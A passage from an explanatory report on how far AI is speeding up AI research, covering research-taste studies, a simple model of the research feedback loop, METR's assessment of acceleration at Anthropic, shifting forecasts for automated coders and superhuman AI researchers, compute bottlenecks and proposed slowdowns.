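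The company's researchers still credit people with most of the central ideas behind its recent models. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, pretraining researchers described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring named only ideas that came from people. AI may have contributed ideas to pretraining first because pretraining has an unusually clear score, the loss, but a few interviews aren't enough to establish that.

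### Comparing the studies

| Study | Starting point | Models | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A measurable goal | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 | Comparison with a human method's gain | 15% and 2% of the gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | An open question | Claude Opus 4.8, then GPT-5.6 Sol | Authors of the original papers | Two rejections |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | A fixed problem with scores | 20 models up to Claude Opus 5.5 | Automatic score on hidden data | Best model 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts |
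| OpenAI | Tasks that researchers delegated | The company's own agents | OpenAI's estimates | 25% to 79%, depending on the task |

Some of the contrast arises because Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that failed in the other studies. But Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8, the model behind the two rejected papers. It was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 1.78. So the same model was roughly as good as experts at choosing experiments for a fixed problem, but couldn't turn an open question into an acceptable paper.

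The studies therefore mostly measure different things. In *TasteVal*, people had already chosen the problem and defined success, and a score after each experiment showed whether an idea had worked. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question and when the answer was good enough.

The models made some similar mistakes in both studies, but these mistakes did more damage without a score. The strongest experts in *TasteVal* first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments in this way. When every experiment is scored, later results can correct a misleading one. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which had no such score, gave up promising hypotheses after a single weak experiment and never returned to them.

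On present evidence, skills carry over only partly. Models trained heavily on checkable tasks have learned to search literature, suggest sensible hypotheses and plan experiments, none of which has a simple right answer. They are much weaker at deciding what is worth doing and when to start again. It is less clear whether they are improving at these decisions as quickly as at checkable work. Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment without scores suggests that they might be, but another of their tests suggests otherwise. In that test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments, and the best predictions closed only about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the greatest accuracy that random variation allows. At the current rate, models would not close 90% of the gap until October 2030.

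### What would settle the question

Submitting AI-written papers to conferences wouldn't be enough, because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes, and reviewers are inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed about roughly a quarter of the decisions.

A better test would give people and AI systems the same 100 new research questions and the same budget for each, covering salaries and computing. At the costs in *TasteVal*, an AI could make about 30 attempts for the price of one expert's. It would have to choose which one to submit, because recognising the best attempt is part of the work. An editor would put all the papers into a common style, and several experts would compare each pair of papers on the same question without knowing which came from an AI. With 100 pairs, the AI's win rate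 would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A year later, other researchers could check which findings had held up and proved useful.

The organisers would need to repeat this with each generation of models, alongside a test like *TasteVal*. If AI's share of wins rose from 5% to 20% to 45% over three rounds, open-ended research would be following checkable work with a delay, and forecasts based on the trend in software would look much more reliable. If the share stayed near 5% while scores on checkable tasks kept rising, those forecasts would probably be too early. The same test could compare other kinds of open-ended work, such as lesson plans or business strategies, but the judges would have to wait to see how the pupils and businesses did.

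## How much will AI speed up AI research?

AI already helps people build its successors, so it can bring general AI closer even if it can't do open-ended research by itself. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of this help. Whether progress keeps getting faster depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how much a shortage of computing power slows research. Some forecasters think neither problem will matter much for now and expect AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027.

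### When the loop speeds up and when it slows down

Software efficiency is the amount of AI ability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good model. A simple model of research relates efficiency to all the research effort so far:

efficiency = (cumulative effort)ʳ

The exponent r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes more work than the last, so a team of constant size progresses more and more slowly. The model uses this slowdown to represent ideas getting harder to find.

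Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so it gets twice as much effort per month. But the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one did. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the change in time:

time for the next doubling / time for the last = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

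If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before. If r is below 1, each is slower. The difference soon becomes large, as an example in which the first doubling takes six months shows:

| | r = 1.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort needed, compared with the previous doubling | 1.59 times | 2.69 times |
| Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | 0.79 times | 1.35 times |
| Time for the fifth doubling | 2.4 months | 20 months |
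| Time for all five | 20 months | 59 months |

With r = 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 29 months. That is impossible, so something would have to stop the loop first, and the formula is only a guide to the loop's early stages.

The calculation assumes that AI does all the research, that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done without duplicating each other's work, and that r stays the same. Above all, it assumes that computing power is not a bottleneck. Researchers need chips for their experiments, and on a fixed number of chips, twice as many researchers have half as much computing power each. One way to include this is to let progress depend on both inputs:

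effort = (research labor)ᵃ × (computing power for experiments)^(1 − a)

If computing power stays fixed, the time ratio becomes 2^(1/r − a). With a = 0.5 and r = 1.5 it is 1.12, so the loop slows down even though ideas are plentiful. It would speed up only if r were above 2. This version is probably a little too pessimistic, because more efficient software also reduces the computing power that many experiments need, and better researchers waste fewer experiments, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in *TasteVal*.

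A faster pace today is weak evidence about r, because doubling the effort per month immediately doubles the growth rate of efficiency, whatever r is. The value of r determines how the growth rate changes after that, and it is hard to estimate from outside a company whose staff, chips and use of AI are all growing at the same time.

### What METR found at Anthropic

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

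METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

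The finding depends partly on models the public has not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three internal models that finished training between July and October. Without the newest ones, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump, with the release of Mythos, and no change in the rate otherwise.

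METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. AI contributes mostly by assisting people. By Anthropic's own measure, described in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude has taken part in more than 90% of the company's AI research and development since August but has led only 26% of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR's view as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, but that the pace could increase further.

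METR also lists reasons why its figure could be wrong. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the present pace look faster by comparison. However, Epoch AI found that progress sped up across the industry when reasoning models appeared in 2024. Most of METR's comparison period came after that, so it was hardly slow by the standards of earlier years.

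### Why a worker's speed-up is not the company's

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR estimates. In informal polls on Slack, users of the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure from a few months earlier. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual productivity differs from the pace of the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

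The median respondent to a METR survey (2026) reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but questions about the value of their work gave a median gain of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times shortly before Mythos was announced.

Records of code avoid the problem of self-reports but have to be converted into research. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa asked what this implies for a researcher's total output, assuming that each line is worth as much as before. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and the two kinds of work combine like this:

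output = √(code × other work)

Eight times the code then gives about 2.8 (√8) times the output. Kwa found an increase of more than 2 times under every standard model he tried. These assumptions are Kwa's own, and he acknowledges that others at METR disagree.

One objection is that researchers' non-coding work may be a strict bottleneck. In that case, even instant coding could at most double the amount of useful code, because it would free up only the half of the day that researchers used to spend coding. If the amount of code rose eightfold, much of the extra code would be of little use. One reader of Kwa's note described something similar at work, where AI makes product ideas easier to test but good ideas turn up about as often as before.

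Experiments need computing power as well as labor, so 2.8 times the research output per person would produce less than 2.8 times the progress. If labor and computing power matter equally, as in the formula with a = 0.5, the pace rises by a factor of √2.8, or about 1.7. METR's figures imply a similar result for AI's part of the acceleration, since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7. The match is partly luck, because both halves are only convenient guesses. But the calculation shows how researchers could honestly feel several times as productive while their company moves less than twice as fast.

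### The missing evidence and Anthropic's threshold

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

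Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, so it had an interest in appearing to progress quickly, but that doesn't explain the result very well. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, and METR's team had not expected to find a large one.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company can meet through either an observed or an expected speed-up. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not because of what it had observed from current ones. When it released Mythos 5.2 a day earlier, it had decided that this model did not trigger the threshold. Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that, given METR's findings, Anthropic could not be confident of that. METR's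 estimate includes a newer internal model, but Mowshowitz thinks the two models are reasonably close in ability.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed forecasts of when this loop might close. In its best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research during 2027. That was the group's mode, the single most likely year, though many readers took it for the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029. When the scenario came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had a median of 2028 for general AI.

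The later forecasts are medians, mostly for the automated coder, which only has to take over the programming. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is harder to achieve because it also has to choose what to investigate.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
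| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

In April the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than it had thought. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, so he lowered the 80%-reliability horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one. If horizons double every four months, that second change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

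Partly because the right horizon is so uncertain, by August the group preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a simple version, in which the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

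That leads to May 2028, but the inputs are largely judgements. Anthropic's staff surveys, corrected for an unusually strong model, suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 and keeping the 5-month doubling time would put the arrival of the automated coder around May 2029.

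The full forecasts were also very uncertain. Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Extrapolations from time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging.

### The November forecast

METR's assessment changed the group's views more than any other evidence. In November Lifland and colleagues wrote that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

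The group used several methods to estimate the date of SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
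| Use a simple model of the feedback loop by the researcher Tom Davidson | 2027, if software can drive the loop without more chips |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method works like the coin program at the beginning. The full model draws its uncertain inputs at random and simulates the coming years. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, then looked at when SAR arrived in them. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, SAR arrived later, because the remaining runs had slower growth.

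Very few runs can have passed this test. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. His inputs partly explain why. An uplift of 2 in August, growing at his rate, would reach about 2.5 by November. If coding is half of a researcher's work, and labor and computing power matter equally, that uplift multiplies the overall pace by only about 1.26. Reaching 1.7 would take an uplift of about 8, which is well on the way to an automated coder, and Kokotajlo didn't expect one for another year. The full model is more complicated than this calculation, and Lifland and colleagues could not reach strong conclusions about where it went wrong.

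The model assigned the observation a probability of less than 4%, which makes the model less credible and is a reason to be careful with the February date. Conditioning on an observation selects the runs that best match it, but can't correct a model with the wrong structure. Lifland and colleagues sensibly treat the February result as one estimate among several.

### How much one report can support

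Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at a little below 50%. He thinks the move towards earlier dates was right but worries that some people are overreacting. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. He points out that small differences in acceleration lead to very different dates, and that the companies had been describing faster internal progress for months.

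The table of methods makes the evidence look broader than it is. Most of the methods rely on METR's assessment, Anthropic's capabilities index or reports from Anthropic's staff. If the index exaggerates progress, or Anthropic's recent gains are temporary, several of the dates will be wrong. OpenAI's falling pretraining loss is separate evidence that progress has sped up, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed.

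The gains from shifting computing power to reinforcement learning could also run out. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the rapid growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. METR's measurements showed no sign of a slowdown by November, but the prediction also covers 2027.

### Computing power and experiments that take time

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version.

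In December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave evidence for both sides. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than additional computing power to recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. But he called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims are compatible because a better training method can reduce the computing power needed to train the final model, even if finding the method took thousands of experiments.

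Anthropic's spending plans suggest it expects to need far more chips. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Serving customers also takes a lot of computing power, so the total doesn't show how much research needs. But the commitments do mean that computing power will keep growing for now, which helps sustain the loop even if r is too low for software alone to do so.

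Some experiments also take time no matter how many researchers there are. Suppose one cycle of research takes ten weeks, seven of thinking and coding and three of waiting for a training run. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the cycle takes 3.7 weeks, so research goes 2.7 times as fast. Even if the thinking and coding were instant, research would go only 3.3 times as fast. To speed it up more, the company would have to shorten the run with more chips, learn the same thing from a smaller experiment, or skip the experiment because its researchers can already predict the result.

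In August, the AI Futures Project made a related change to its forecasting model. A better training method doesn't improve the AI researchers until the company has trained a new model with it, and allowing for this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely. The delay affects what happens after SAR more than the date of SAR. Anthropic's three internal models finished training within about four months of each other, so at present the company doesn't have to wait long for a stronger model.

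### Slowing down on purpose

When general AI arrives also depends on what people decide to do about it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call for slower improvement, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR, whose assessment period ran until late October, found no slowdown at Anthropic.

Anthropic has little reason to slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's securities filing to mean that most of the slowing has to happen across the whole industry. He also finds that Anthropic's main business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI develop its own successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A slowdown is therefore more likely to come from an agreement or a law than from one company's restraint.

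In November Amodei proposed several elements of such a law. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents them as a minimum. One element is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. A fixed wait has a larger proportional effect as progress speeds up. In the example with r = 1.5, the first doubling takes six months and the tenth takes about three weeks. Adding a 75-day wait to each doubling would make the tenth take about 14 weeks. In practice the delay would be shorter, because the older model could keep helping during the wait.

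Governments or companies would also need to agree on what to limit. OpenAI has proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks this is much better than measuring computing power alone, because much of the acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A company could keep improving its models without exceeding a limit on the size of training runs.

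The possibility of a slowdown lowers any forecast that assumes there won't be one. If someone gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent that, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%.

### Measurements that would decide

We would already learn a lot from repeating METR's assessment in May 2027. Lifland and colleagues use a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November, so the part above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If it grew by the same factor again, the speed-up would be about 3.5 times by May 2027. A result near that would make SAR in 2027 look likely. If the speed-up were still below 2, the forecast would probably be too early, either because ideas were getting harder to find or because experiments had become the bottleneck.

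To tell these two explanations apart, a company could vary computing power separately from AI help. For three months, it might give some research teams twice their usual computing power, give others twice their usual budget for AI agents, and leave the rest unchanged. If extra agents helped nearly as much as extra computing power, software improvements could sustain the feedback loop for some time. If extra agents added little without more chips, the number of chips would limit how fast research could speed up. The company could also have some teams go back to last year's models for the same three months, which would measure AI's contribution directly, without asking people how productive they feel.

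Estimating r requires longer records. The company would have to track its cumulative research effort, by both people and AI, and the computing power it needs to reach a fixed level of ability. If the computing power needed falls to about 35% of its earlier value while cumulative effort doubles, r is about 1.5, and if it falls only to about 62%, r is about 0.7. Counting AI's work is the difficult part, because a thousand agents trying similar ideas may contribute no more than ten trying different ones.
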